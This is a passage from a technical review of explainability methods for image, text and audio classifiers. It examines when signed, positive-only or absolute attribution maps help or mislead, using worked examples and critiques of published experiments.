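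In the ImageNet test of Grad-CAM, taking absolute values of the gradients reduced the localisation error slightly, from 59.65% to 58.19%. Selvaraju and colleagues warned that most ImageNet images contain only one class, so the test does not fully measure whether a map distinguishes between classes. A method can locate objects well without explaining why the network chose one label over another.

Randomisation tests, which replace a network's learned weights with random ones, later became a standard check on these methods. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) offers a single theory of why maps from guided backpropagation and the z-plus rule change so little in these tests. Both methods remove negative terms at each layer, which pulls the map towards the pattern of active neurons and eventually towards the input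 image. In tests on VGG-16, applying such rules to more layers made the maps more similar to the input image, and the effect was stronger with random weights than with trained ones.

Zheng and colleagues dispute part of the earlier explanation, arguing that if convergence were the whole cause, no change to the top layers should matter. But when they deleted most of the weights in those layers instead of randomising them, the maps lost much of their content. The two accounts may still be compatible, because Sixt and colleagues' theorem excludes some matrices with zero or orthogonal columns, which such deletions could easily produce. The newer theory has the advantage of covering guided backpropagation, whose matrices can contain negative numbers.

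Zheng and colleagues propose treating these maps as pictures of the information a network uses, not as scores for each pixel. To test this, they fed guided backpropagation maps back into an image classifier and found that the original decision was more likely to be correct when the map alone was enough to sustain it. The maps may therefore help predict whether a decision is correct, but under this interpretation their values are not contributions to a particular class.

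### Tests on vision transformers

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks. The results do not carry over easily to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and use a mechanism called attention to combine information from them. *HiLRP* (2026) compared 14 attribution methods on 10 architectures and found that no earlier method was reliable on every family of vision transformers.

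In *What Helps—and What Hurts*, Su and Luo (2026) propose BiCAM, a transformer method that applies no ReLU to its attributions. They compared it with methods that produce only positive maps, on PASCAL VOC photographs that contain several objects. The overlap between the highlighted area and the true object, divided by their combined area, was 0.370 for the positive part of BiCAM's map and 0.356 for AG-CAM, the best of the older methods. BiCAM also did better in a test that removes patches in order of their attributions, with 0.463 against 0.427.

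The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keeping negative values, because BiCAM also uses only the last eight of the network's twelve layers, while AG-CAM uses them all. With all twelve layers, BiCAM's overlap fell to 0.284, well below AG-CAM's, but its score in the removal test rose slightly to 0.475. Keeping negative values may help to rank patches by their effect on the classifier's score without helping to outline the object. That would make sense, because a positive-only map gives irrelevant and opposing patches the same value of zero and so can't rank one below the other.

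On ImageNet, Su and Luo rescaled each complete map to run from 0 to 1 and kept the values above 0.5. Of the area BiCAM highlighted, 59% belonged to the object, compared with 83% for AG-CAM. They attribute the difference to the signed values, which spread the highlighted area more widely. As in the Grad-CAM test, a signed map is at a disadvantage if rescaling moves zero above the bottom of the scale.

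A cleaner test favours discarding negative values. *DEX-AR* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2026) explains models that describe images in words, using the gradient of each generated word's logit with respect to the model's attention. The paper tests the method with and without a ReLU, which sets negative gradients to zero, in four models, using either the last layer or all layers. The ReLU improved the overlap with the named object in seven of the eight comparisons and reduced it by 0.1 points in the other. For LLaVA, the overlap rose from 24.5% to 33.1% with the last layer and from 31.6% to 36.3% with all layers.

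This does not contradict the results on guided backpropagation, because DEX-AR calculates a separate gradient at each layer and applies the ReLU to it once. It never sends a filtered gradient back through further ReLUs. Its maps can still distinguish between words. In one example, they marked a grey cat for the first "cat" in a sentence and an orange cat for the second. But overlap with the named object measures only how well a map finds that object, and these maps by design omit any region that counted against the word.

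Some negative attributions in transformers may also be artefacts that are better removed. Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, trace them to operations such as layer normalisation, which divides a layer's values by their standard deviation. Suppose a score is a / b, with a = 6 and b = 2. Gradient times input gives +3 to a and −3 to b, so the attributions sum to zero although the score is 3. In layer normalisation, the divisor depends on the same inputs as the numerator, so negative attributions through the divisor can cancel the inputs' positive attributions through the numerator.

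Mehri and colleagues treat the divisor as a constant when calculating gradients, which leaves +3 for a and nothing for b. Together with similar changes to other operations, this raised the average score of one method, FullGrad+, from 48.1 to 62.8 across four datasets, in a test that removed the most influential parts of each image first. Applying a ReLU at the end could not have made the same correction, because negative values may already have cancelled genuine support by then. It would also hide any region that really did lower the score.

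## What can negative attributions reveal?

Opposing evidence is most useful when a decision is wrong or uncertain. Comparing the positive and negative masses can help show what kind of mistake a classifier made.

Suppose the film-review classifier wrongly labels two favourable reviews as unfavourable. Both have a logit of −0.6 for "favourable", which gives a probability of 0.35. The first has a positive mass of 0.3 and a negative mass of 0.9, while the second has 3.0 and 3.6. In the first review, the classifier detected almost no evidence for the correct class, perhaps because the critic used praise it had not learned to recognise. In the second, it detected plenty of praise, but the criticism outweighed the praise, perhaps because the critic was quoting other people's complaints. More training examples of unusual praise might fix the first error but probably not the second.

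This diagnosis requires knowing the correct class, because that is the class being explained. The same comparison of positive and negative masses can be used for an uncertain decision even when the correct class is unknown. If both masses are small, the classifier found little evidence for or against the class, and if both are large, it found strong evidence on both sides.

### Removing the opposing evidence

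Yi, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers*, tested whether negative attributions really mark evidence that lowers a classifier's confidence. Their method estimates what the classifier would predict without each patch of 8 × 8 pixels. A generative model fills the patch with several plausible alternatives, based on the surrounding pixels, and the classifier's probabilities for these altered images are averaged. The attribution of patch i to class y is

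aᵢ = log₂ [p(y | image) / p(y | image without patch i)]

If a class has a probability of 0.4 with the patch and 0.5 without it, the attribution is log₂ 0.8, or about −0.32 bits.

Plausible replacements matter because classifiers often lose confidence when an image looks unnatural. In a photograph of a ptarmigan, a kind of grouse, replacing part of the background with random noise lowered the classifier's probability for "ptarmigan" from 0.44 to 0.16, while replacing part of the bird lowered it only to 0.19. An artefact of this size could easily make a patch that counts against a class look like one that supports it.

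Yi and colleagues then removed increasing amounts of the negative evidence from ImageNet photographs. The average probability of the top class rose, and they conclude that the evidence was negative. This result partly follows from the method's definition, which counts a patch as negative only if replacing it raises the probability. But patches can interact, so the test still adds information by showing that the effect persisted when many were removed together. Removing opposing evidence raises confidence in the top class even if that class is wrong, so the test doesn't show that doing so makes a classifier more accurate.

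One example from Yi and colleagues shows how opposing evidence can explain an error. The image network VGG19 labelled an ox as a hartebeest, a kind of antelope. In the attribution maps, the face supported "ox", while the horns opposed "ox" and supported "hartebeest". The network had therefore detected evidence for the correct class, but the horns outweighed it. Yi and colleagues trace this to the training photographs, in which every hartebeest has horns but some oxen do not. Adding photographs of horned oxen would be a sensible remedy. A positive-only map for "hartebeest" would have highlighted the horns but not shown that the face supported "ox".

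Maps for single classes are less helpful when no class stands out. For one photograph, VGG19's top three classes were zucchini (0.20), slug (0.18) and acorn (0.14). In such cases, Yi and colleagues average each patch's attributions over all the classes, weighting each class by its predicted probability. The result is never negative and shows which patches changed the prediction most, whichever class they made more likely. For this photograph, it highlighted a plant at the bottom.

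### "Against this class" and "for that class"

A region that counts against one class need not support any particular rival. Suppose that three features make these contributions to the logits of the cat, lynx and car classifier:

| Feature | Cat | Lynx | Car | Cat minus lynx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointed ears | +1 | +2 | 0 | −1 |
| Snow | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Whiskers | +2 | +2 | 0 | 0 |

The snow is evidence against "cat" but not for "lynx". A map of the cat logit shows the ears as supporting evidence and the snow as opposing evidence, while a map of the difference between the cat and lynx logits shows both as equally negative. The second map doesn't show the whiskers, although they are the main reason the classifier prefers "cat" to "car".

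Checking whether a negative region supports a rival class requires explaining the rival class too. Yi and colleagues did this for a photograph of a bell cote, a small structure that holds a church bell. The bell supported "bell cote", while a clock opposed it and supported "analog clock". In an underwater photograph, a diver supported "scuba diver" and opposed "coral reef", while the reef supported "coral reef" and opposed "scuba diver". But a snow leopard's face supported both "snow leopard" and "tiger".

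### Subtracting a rival's map

Contrastive methods explain why a classifier chose one class rather than another. The simplest one calculates an attribution map for each class and subtracts one from the other. If both maps contain contributions to logits, measured with the same linear method and baseline, the result is an attribution map for the difference between the two logits. This is no longer true if software first rescales each map to its own maximum.

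Gu, Yang and Tresp, in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, apply subtraction to layer-wise relevance propagation. They use it mainly with the z-plus rule, which tends to produce nearly the same map for every class. Their method has four steps:

1. Pass the logit of the chosen class, such as "zebra", back to the pixels.
2. Divide the same total equally among all the other classes and pass it back from them, which gives a map for "not zebra".
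3. Subtract the second map from the first.
4. Set the negative results to zero.

For example, a photograph of a zebra and an elephant might give these values:

| Region | "Zebra" | "Not zebra" | Difference | Final map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra's stripes | 5 | 3 | +2 | 2 |
| Elephant's trunk | 3 | 5 | −2 | 0 |
| Horizon | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 0 | 2 |

The subtraction removes what the two maps share, such as the strong edge at the horizon. Both maps start with the same total, so neither needs rescaling, but the differences always add up to zero and therefore do not show how strongly the network favoured "zebra". The last step then hides the trunk, which was the evidence for the alternative.

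Gu and colleagues also tried representing "not zebra" by reversing the signs of the weights leading into the zebra output. With either representation, their maps for photographs of zebras and elephants marked only the animal whose class was being explained, while the ordinary method marked both animals for both classes. They note that the maps for similar classes remained similar.

They also covered a small square around each map's highest point and measured how far the correct class's score fell. On the image network AlexNet, the average fall was 0.16 with ordinary relevance propagation and about 0.21 with the contrastive versions. On VGG16, the difference was much smaller, with falls of 0.37 for the ordinary method and 0.38 and 0.39 for the contrastive versions. Guided backpropagation produced the largest fall on VGG16, 0.45, even though its maps hardly depend on the class. The test is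 therefore a poor measure of whether a map separates one class from another, because covering a feature that several classes share also lowers the correct class's score.

### Separate positive and negative maps

Reversing the sign of every gradient lets Grad-CAM show evidence against a class. The weights of the feature maps change sign, and so does the weighted sum of the maps. The final ReLU then keeps the values that were originally negative, which the ordinary map sets to zero. In the previous section's picture of a cat and a dog, the reversed map for "cat" is therefore 0 at the cat and 2 at the dog.

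The reversed map is sometimes called a counterfactual explanation, because removing the highlighted regions should make the network more confident in "cat". This is a prediction from gradients, so confirming it requires removing the regions and running the network again. The map shows that the dog counts against "cat", but it isn't contrastive, because it doesn't show whether the dog supports "dog", "wolf" or no class in particular.

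*A matter of attitude* (Llorente, Boal and Sánchez-Úbeda, 2023) splits the gradient into two maps. The positive map shows pixels that would raise the class's score if brightened, and the negative map shows pixels that would raise it if darkened. A negative value therefore measures how sensitive the score is to a change in the pixel, not how much the pixel contributed to the score. For each pixel, each map takes the gradient of its sign with the largest magnitude across the three colour channels, so a pixel with gradients of +3, −3 and +1 appears in both maps with a value of 3.

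They also propose two maps that take the other classes into account. An "active" map keeps a class's gradient at a pixel only if it is the highest of any class, and an "inactive" map keeps it only if it is the lowest. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the cat score at a rate of 0.2 and the lynx score at 0.5. The positive map for "cat" shows the pixel, but the active map leaves it out because the gradient for "lynx" is higher.

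Llorente and colleagues tested the maps on six combinations of networks and image collections. They blackened pixels in order of importance and plotted how often the predicted class stayed the same. The area under this curve is smaller when the map's top-ranked pixels matter more to the prediction. They then repeated the test with white pixels, which should lower the class's score most where the gradient is negative.

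| Map | Area with black pixels | Area with white pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute gradient | 0.23–0.49 | 0.21–0.46 |
| Positive | 0.11–0.37 | – |
| Active | 0.11–0.39 | – |
| Negative | – | 0.11–0.37 |
| Inactive | – | 0.12–0.42 |

The separate positive and negative maps beat the absolute one in every combination. This is expected if the signs are correct, because an absolute map also selects pixels whose blackening should help the class. Comparing gradients across classes brought no clear further gain. The active map never beat the positive one, and the inactive map beat the negative one only once. This may be partly because the active and inactive maps contain many zeros, leaving nothing to remove after about half the pixels.

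### Why opposing evidence needs its counterpart

A negative-only map can make weak negative evidence look strong. Suppose one photograph has a positive mass of 12 and a negative mass of 0.5, and another has a positive mass of 3 and a negative mass of 2.5. If software scales each map to its own maximum, the two negative-only maps can look equally intense, even though the negative evidence hardly affected the first photograph's score and cancelled most of the positive evidence in the second.

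Hiding the supporting evidence also makes negative regions harder to interpret. A negative strip may be the other side of an edge that supports the class, which is clear only if the map also shows the positive side. If the map explains a probability, a negative region may have raised the class's own logit while raising a rival's more. As with the film review, a reader could also misread the classifier's decision, because a negative-only map for the bell cote would mark only the clock.

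### Diagnosing wrong answers about sounds

In *TRACE*, Morais, Kim and colleagues (2026) use signed attributions to study why audio-language models, which answer questions about recordings, make mistakes. They assembled ten-second scenes from individual sounds, so they knew exactly what occurred and when. They asked five models yes/no questions about whether sounds occurred, in what order, and how often.

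The explanation method divides the recording into 20 half-second windows, silences them in different combinations and estimates each window's Shapley value. In the comparison below, the explained score is the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no", so a positive attribution supports "yes" and a negative one supports "no". Elsewhere in the paper, a positive attribution supports whichever answer the model gave. Net attribution is the positive mass on the sounds in question minus the negative mass on them, both expressed as fractions.

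| Question | Correct answer | Net attribution, model right | Net attribution, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the sound occur? | Yes | +0.420 | +0.098 |
| Questions about order | Yes | +0.166 | −0.026 |
| Questions about order | No | −0.051 | +0.112 |

When a model missed a sound, the sound still supported "yes" on average, but only weakly. Something else must have outweighed it, such as other sounds or a general tendency to answer "no", which most of the models had. If a model tends to answer "no" even to a silent recording, that tendency would be part of the base value and would not appear in any window's attribution.

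In the errors about order, by contrast, when the models said "yes" but the correct answer was "no", the relevant sounds supported "yes". The models apparently located the right sounds but got their order wrong. The opposite error is less clear, because the sounds' attribution of −0.026 is so close to zero that they hardly favoured either answer.

Some of this pattern follows from completeness, because a wrong "no" has a lower score than a correct "yes" and so its attributions tend to be lower. But the totals do not determine which windows receive the lower attributions, so it is informative that the attributions of the relevant sounds changed sign for questions about order but not for questions about presence.

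An absolute map would not reveal this difference. It could show only that attribution was usually concentrated on the right part of the recording, even when the models were wrong. In 67% to 73% of wrong answers, depending on the model, the relevant sounds received more attribution per second than the recording as a whole. Morais and colleagues conclude that better sound detection alone would not fix the errors about order and counting.

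The method worked less well for counting. When the correct answer was "no", net attribution should have been negative, but it was +0.019, and only two of the five models had the expected sign. Morais and colleagues point out that a count depends on all the occurrences together, so a single occurrence may not favour either answer. Because they estimated each set of Shapley values from only four or five random orders, they draw conclusions from averages over thousands of questions, not from individual maps.

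### When the reason is an absence

Even a signed map can miss the reason for a decision if that reason is the absence of something from the input. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if the concept's presence would lower its activation. A network might recognise an Irish setter partly because the picture lacks the snout of a similar breed, the Sussex spaniel. A map cannot show this evidence, because no pixels in the picture correspond to the missing snout.

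Suppose a network scores the class "no green pixel" by adding 0.1 for each red or blue pixel and subtracting 3 if there is a green one. An image with ten red and blue pixels scores 1, and each pixel gets an attribution of +0.1 against a black baseline. This attribution map shows ten weak pieces of supporting evidence but nothing about green. Adding one green pixel lowers the score to −2, and that pixel gets −3, so the new map shows that the score depends on whether green is present.

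A different baseline can sometimes solve the problem. With an average baseline, the absence of "bad" from a film review counts towards a positive classification, but only because the classifier has a separate feature for that word. The same approach doesn't work for the absence of a spaniel's snout from a photograph, because no fixed set of pixels represents the snout.

Hesse and colleagues instead explain a class's score on images from other classes, which they call non-target attribution. To find what counts against "Irish setter", one computes attributions to the setter score on photographs of spaniels and other animals. If the network relies on the absence of a spaniel's snout to identify setters, the snout should get a negative attribution in the spaniel photographs.

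They first tried this on a small network built by hand to detect rightward movement in the absence of leftward movement. On a sequence with only rightward movement, integrated gradients marked that movement as supporting evidence but did not reveal the second condition. When they explained the same output on a sequence with movement in both directions, the leftward movement received negative attributions. A small network trained to detect green pixels gave a similar result.

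One test for encoded absences in ordinary image networks used the 100 photographs that most strongly activated each channel in a late layer. Either a random patch or one of the patches that activated the channel least was pasted into a corner of each photograph. In VGG19, the average activation fell from 2.98 to 2.68 with random patches and to 0.94 with the least activating ones. The difference between the two kinds of patch was significant for all 512 channels. This is not very surprising, because the definition of an encoded absence requires only that some concept lowers the activation, and the patches were chosen for their low activations.

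In ResNet-50, pasting in the least activating patches for the most important channel changed 84% of correct predictions, compared with 8% for random patches. But a pasted patch can also add evidence for another class. When Hesse and colleagues allowed the patches only to suppress neurons, the least activating patches changed 8.2% of correct predictions and random patches changed 3.5%. Suppression alone therefore changed some decisions, but far fewer than the first comparison suggests.

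Their experiment with photographs of skin lesions shows why this matters in practice. They added a colourful patch to every benign training image and to no malignant one, so a network could learn to look for the patch instead of examining the lesion. A common remedy is to penalise the network during training if the patch gets a large attribution to the correct class, which here is "benign". Hesse and colleagues compared this with a version that also penalises the patch's attribution to "malignant" on the same images:

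| Accuracy on test images | No penalty | Penalty for "benign" | Penalty for both classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches on benign images, as in training | 99% | 92% | 89% |
| No patches | 51% | 77% | 81% |
| Patches on malignant images instead | 2% | 41% | 59% |

With the usual penalty, the network largely stopped using the patch as evidence for "benign" but still used it as evidence against "malignant". It recognised only 17% of malignant lesions that had a patch. The two classes have separate outputs, so a penalty on one can leave the other unchanged. The film-review classifier cannot have this problem because it has only one logit.

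With both penalties, the network was as accurate on images without patches as one trained without the bias. Hesse and colleagues take this as a sign that they had removed the bias, but some of it seems to have remained. The network still recognised only 43% of malignant lesions with a patch, compared with 88% of those without one (last row).

Non-target attribution roughly doubled the computation needed in this experiment, and the amount grows with the number of classes. It also requires images that contain the suppressing concept. Because attributions can be noisy, a negative attribution on such an image doesn't prove that the classifier encodes the concept's absence, but inserting the concept into an image of the target class tests this directly. When Hesse and colleagues added colourful patches to malignant images, the average score for "malignant" fell from −0.06 to −0.73, and the total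 negative attribution rose from 927 to 1,469. The 927 units were present before the patches were added, so a map can contain a lot of negative attribution unrelated to the inserted concept.

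## When do absolute values help, and what do they hide?

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman introduced the best-known absolute map for image networks in 2013. They took the gradient of a class's score with respect to each of a pixel's three colour values, removed the signs and displayed the largest of the three. A pixel is bright in this map if a small change in its colour would change the score a lot. The map doesn't show whether making the pixel lighter or darker would raise the score, but in many photographs, knowing this would do little to explain why the network chose the class.

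### Light balls and dark balls

Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute gradients gave clearer pictures than signed ones on ImageNet photographs. They suggest this is because a network must recognise objects in any colour and lighting. Brightening a white ball on a dark background makes it stand out more and raises the score for "ball", while brightening a dark ball on a light background makes it stand out less and lowers the score. The gradient is therefore positive on the white ball and negative on the dark one, although both are evidence for the same class.

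Suppose a network scores "ball" by the difference in average brightness between the ball and its background, regardless of which is brighter. The ball covers 100 pixels and the background 900.

| | Light ball, dark background | Dark ball, light background |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness of ball and background | 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.2 and 0.9 |
| Score for "ball" | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Gradient at each ball pixel | +0.01 | −0.01 |
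| Gradient at each background pixel | −0.001 | +0.001 |
| Ball's contribution, black baseline | +0.9 | −0.2 |
| Ball's contribution, baseline with the ball painted over | +0.7 | +0.7 |

An absolute gradient map marks the ball in both pictures because each ball pixel has a gradient nine times as large as a background pixel's. A positive-only gradient map marks the ball in the first picture but the background in the second.

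Smilkov and colleagues recommend keeping the signs if the objects always have the same colour, as in MNIST, where handwritten digits are white on black. In an image of a 3, the gradient for "3" may be negative in the gaps on the left, where extra ink would turn the digit into an 8. A map of absolute values could highlight these gaps in the same way as the strokes.

The choice therefore depends on whether an increase in a feature means the same thing in every input. It usually does for the number of times a review contains "dull", but not for the brightness of a pixel in a photograph.

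### Why the argument is weaker for contributions

The sign of a contribution shows whether a feature raised the score relative to the baseline, not whether increasing the feature's value would raise it. If the baseline represents the absence of the ball, the light and dark balls get the same sign. In the last row of the table, the baseline is the same picture with the ball painted over in the background colour. Going from this baseline to the dark ball lowers the brightness by 0.7, and the gradient is negative along the way. Multiplying the two negative numbers gives a contribution of +0.7, the same as for the light ball.

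With a black baseline, however, the dark ball gets −0.2 and its background gets +0.9. Taking absolute values does not help, because the background still gets the larger value. Smilkov and colleagues point out that an entirely black ball would never appear in a map that multiplies gradients by pixel values, since its pixels are all zero. Taking absolute values leaves those zeros unchanged, so a black ball needs a different baseline.

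If a contribution is still negative with a suitable baseline, it is real evidence against the class, as with the word "dull" in the film review. The argument about light and dark balls doesn't justify removing the sign of such a contribution. It supports taking absolute values of sensitivities in images, but many absolute-value maps, including Captum's default display, can show either sensitivities or contributions.

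### Squaring gradients before averaging them

Mehrpanah and colleagues give a mathematical argument for squaring gradients, which also removes their signs. It applies to methods such as SmoothGrad, which average the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Let u be the change that the noise makes to one feature. The score is the sum of an odd part, which changes sign when u does, and an even part, which is the same for u and −u. The even part has opposite slopes at u and −u, so its gradients cancel if the noise is symmetric. The averaged gradient therefore depends only on the odd part.

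Suppose a pixel already has the ideal brightness for a class, so the score near the input is 5 − u², where u is the change in the pixel's brightness. The slope, −2u, averages to zero over the added noise, so SmoothGrad gives the pixel no attribution even though any change to it lowers the score. Squaring the slope before averaging gives 4σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, or 1 when σ = 0.5.

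A feature with a constant slope of +1 or −1 also gets 1. The squared map therefore shows the pixel that SmoothGrad missed, but it does not distinguish a feature at its ideal value from one that steadily raises or lowers the score.

Removing signs before averaging can also make noise look like importance. The average of the squared gradients equals the square of the average gradient plus the variance of the gradients. Smilkov and colleagues showed that the gradient at one pixel can fluctuate strongly between two images that look identical. If such fluctuations are random, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, averaging 50 signed gradients typically reduces them to about 0.14. The average absolute value stays near 0.8 and the average square near 1, however many gradients one averages. Much of the noise reduction that SmoothGrad was designed for is therefore lost unless the signs are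 kept until after averaging.

Squared results still depend on the noise level. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that squared SmoothGrad attributions can contradict each other at different levels. In the example above, the pixel with ideal brightness gets 0.25 at σ = 0.25 and 4 at σ = 1, while the feature with a constant slope gets 1 both times, so the two features swap ranks. Mehrpanah and colleagues propose averaging the squared results over many noise levels.

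Squaring was tested on ImageNet with a deletion test, which removes pixels in order of attribution and tracks how quickly the classifier loses confidence. Lower scores are better because they mean confidence falls faster.

| Method | Gradients | Squared gradients |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.179 | 0.157 |
| Integrated gradients, without multiplying by the input | 0.182 | 0.168 |
| Integrated gradients, multiplied by the input | 0.204 | 0.187 |

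The improvements are statistically significant, but Mehrpanah and colleagues ranked pixels in an unusual way for the unsquared methods. They used the negative of the gradient because their formula for the average gradient contains a minus sign. That minus sign is part of the calculation and doesn't change what a positive gradient means. The results therefore do not show that squaring beats the usual order, from the most positive value to the most negative.

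### Guided AbsoluteGrad

Huang and Liu argue that the size of a gradient matters to an explanation whatever its sign. Their method, Guided AbsoluteGrad, makes several noisy copies of the image (20 in their main comparison), calculates the gradient for each copy and averages the absolute values. It multiplies each pixel's average by a "guide" based on the variance of that pixel's signed gradients across the copies. The guide is 1 for the 15% of pixels with the highest variance and the variance itself for the rest, so pixels whose gradients vary little appear faint in the map.

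The method treats fluctuating gradients as a sign of importance, while SmoothGrad treats them as noise and averages them out. Huang and Liu reason that changing an important feature should make its gradient swing between negative and positive. This is plausible for a pixel at its ideal brightness, but the method would also rate a pixel as important if its gradient fluctuated for no meaningful reason.

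In their most useful experiment for the question of signs, they modified five existing methods: SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and two of its variants. The table gives each modification's average score relative to the original methods, where 1.00 means no change. The three numbers in each cell are for ImageNet photographs, skin lesions and photographs of places.

| Modification | RCAP (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
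|---|---|---|---|
| Positive gradients only | 1.71, 1.00, 2.26 | 0.94, 0.96, 0.89 | 1.05, 1.00, 1.10 |
| Negative gradients only | 1.34, 0.98, 1.73 | 1.08, 1.02, 1.11 | 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 |
| Absolute gradients | 2.00, 0.98, 1.64 | 1.05, 0.98, 1.03 | 1.11, 1.01, 1.12 |
| Variance guide | 2.62, 1.35, 3.20 | 0.96, 0.99, 0.97 | 1.13, 1.00, 1.20 |
| Absolute gradients and guide | 2.86, 1.35, 3.32 | 0.99, 0.98, 1.01 | 1.15, 1.00, 1.21 |

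Insertion reverses the deletion test by restoring the highest-ranked pixels first. RCAP, Huang and Liu's own measure, restores the top 10% of pixels, then 20%, and so on up to 50%. At each step, it multiplies the classifier's probability for the class by the restored pixels' share of the map's total value.

Absolute gradients improved insertion on all three datasets but worsened deletion on two. Positive gradients improved deletion on all three. This may be because recognising a restored object requires both its dark and light parts, while deletion works best if it removes only pixels whose loss lowers the score. Negative gradients alone lost just 2% on insertion, so they too tend to lie on the object, as the example of the dark ball would predict.

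The large gains in RCAP are weaker evidence. Even keeping only the negative gradients raised it by 34% on ImageNet and 73% on Places. RCAP uses maps rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which probably explains much of these gains. Rescaling a signed map moves zero towards the middle of the range, so thousands of irrelevant pixels each add to the total. Discarding one sign, or taking absolute values, puts those pixels back near zero.

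Most of the benefit of Guided AbsoluteGrad also seems to come from the guide. Adding absolute values to the guide raised RCAP by a further 9% on ImageNet and 4% on places, but didn't raise it on skin lesions. It also slightly worsened deletion scores on ImageNet and places.

### Removing signs at each step of a path

A method can also remove the signs of gradients and still produce negative attributions. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, propose a method of this kind, known as ERIG. Like integrated gradients, ERIG moves from a baseline to the input in small steps. At each step, it divides the change in the score, δf, among the features according to these weights:

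wᵢ = exp(gᵢ² / τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ² / τ)

Here gᵢ is the gradient for feature i, and τ controls how evenly the method spreads the weights. The feature's attribution is the sum of wᵢ × δf over all steps. The weights are positive and add up to one, so the attributions satisfy completeness. A feature gets a negative attribution only if its weight tends to be high at steps where the score falls.

Myana and colleagues also tested a signed variant, which multiplies each weight by the sign of the feature's gradient. Applied to the film review from the first section, with an empty review as the baseline and their usual setting of τ = 3, the two versions give these values:

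| Word | Contribution | ERIG | Signed variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | +2.0 | +0.21 | +0.21 |
| moving | +1.0 | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| but | +0.3 | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| dull | −2.5 | +0.45 | −0.45 |
| Total | +0.8 | +0.80 | −0.10 |

ERIG gives "dull" a positive attribution that makes up more than half of the total. A linear model's score rises steadily from the empty review to the full one, so ERIG gives every word a share of the increase, even "dull", which lowers the score. The signed variant gives "dull" the correct sign, but its attributions no longer add up to the logit.

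Myana and colleagues argue that the sign of an ERIG attribution is meaningful because it shows whether a feature mattered more while the score was rising or while it was falling. But a reader could easily mistake this for whether the feature itself raised or lowered the score.

They compared the versions on six image networks:

| Measure | ERIG | Signed variant |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the object (higher is better) | 0.11–0.16 | 0.18–0.25 |
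| Pixels correctly marked as object or background | 60–71% | 49–53% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.41–0.73 | 0.31–0.44 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.33–0.56 | 0.70–0.80 |

The signed variant overlapped more with the object on every network but did worse on both insertion and deletion. It was also less stable, with slight noise in the image changing its maps about 2 to 200 times as much as ERIG's, depending on the network. A tiny change to the image can flip the sign of a gradient close to zero, which reverses the feature's share of that step.

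Myana and colleagues suggest that the gain in overlap comes from cancellation. In their explanation, an object's pixels tend to push the score in a consistent direction along the path, so their signed shares accumulate, while background pixels push it one way and then the other, so their shares cancel. On this account, ERIG measures how strongly the network responds to a pixel, and the signed variant measures how consistent the direction of that response is.

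Part of this explanation is doubtful because the share of correctly marked pixels, shown in the second row of the table, fell on every network. It should have risen if signs had mainly removed the background from the map. The signed maps probably marked much more of the background too. Myana and colleagues averaged their results over 19 brightness thresholds. A map that marked the whole picture at half the thresholds and nothing at the rest would average 50% of pixels right, whatever the object's size. If the object filled a third of the picture, the map's average overlap with it would be about 0.17, not far below the signed variant's scores.

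Such a pattern could come from rescaling a signed map so that zero falls in the middle, although ordinary integrated gradients, which are also signed, did not show it in the same tests. The losses on insertion and deletion show more clearly that the sign of the gradient at a single step can make a map worse. They fit the view that the case against signs is strongest for sensitivities, but they do not show that removing the signs of finished contributions would help.

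### Random weights and similar maps

The best-known dispute over absolute values concerns randomisation tests, which are based on the assumption that an explanation should change if random weights replace the learned ones. In the workshop paper *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights one layer at a time, from the layer that outputs the class scores back towards the pixels. After each replacement, they computed new explanation maps for the same images and compared them with the originals.

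They used 200 ImageNet photographs and 200 MNIST digits, and measured similarity with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the pixels in two maps. The correlation is 1 if the orders are the same, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. They took absolute values before ranking the pixels.

Many of the maps changed surprisingly little. On the digits, the correlation for integrated gradients stayed close to 1 even for networks with random weights. Adebayo and colleagues suspected that the maps mostly reflected simple features such as edges, which a network can detect before training because of how its layers are connected.

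### The reply: shared zeros and missing signs

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of integrated gradients, replied in *A Note About* that the high correlation on digits came from taking absolute values in the analysis and including pixels that must get an attribution of zero in any network.

Integrated gradients assign zero to every pixel that has the same value in the input and the baseline. With a black baseline, this includes every black pixel, and nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black. When two maps are compared by absolute value, these pixels tie for the lowest rank in both, and all the others rank above them. The two maps therefore agree closely even if the attributions of the remaining pixels are unrelated.

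The size of this effect is easy to calculate. If a fraction q of the pixels is zero in both maps and the other values are unrelated positive numbers, the expected rank correlation is about

3q / (3q + (1 − q)²)

This gives 0.86 if half the pixels are zero and 0.98 if 80% are. Sundararajan and Taly found a similar pattern with random numbers, where the correlation exceeded 0.8 once half the values were shared zeros. One would therefore expect a correlation near 1 on MNIST from two unrelated networks.

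When they ranked only the non-black pixels, still using absolute values, the correlation dropped sharply as soon as the output layer had random weights. It then settled at around 0.4 instead of zero because integrated gradients multiply the average gradient by the difference between pixel and baseline, which here is the pixel's brightness. The brightness is the same for both networks, so a bright pixel will usually get a larger absolute attribution than a dim one, even if the gradients are random.

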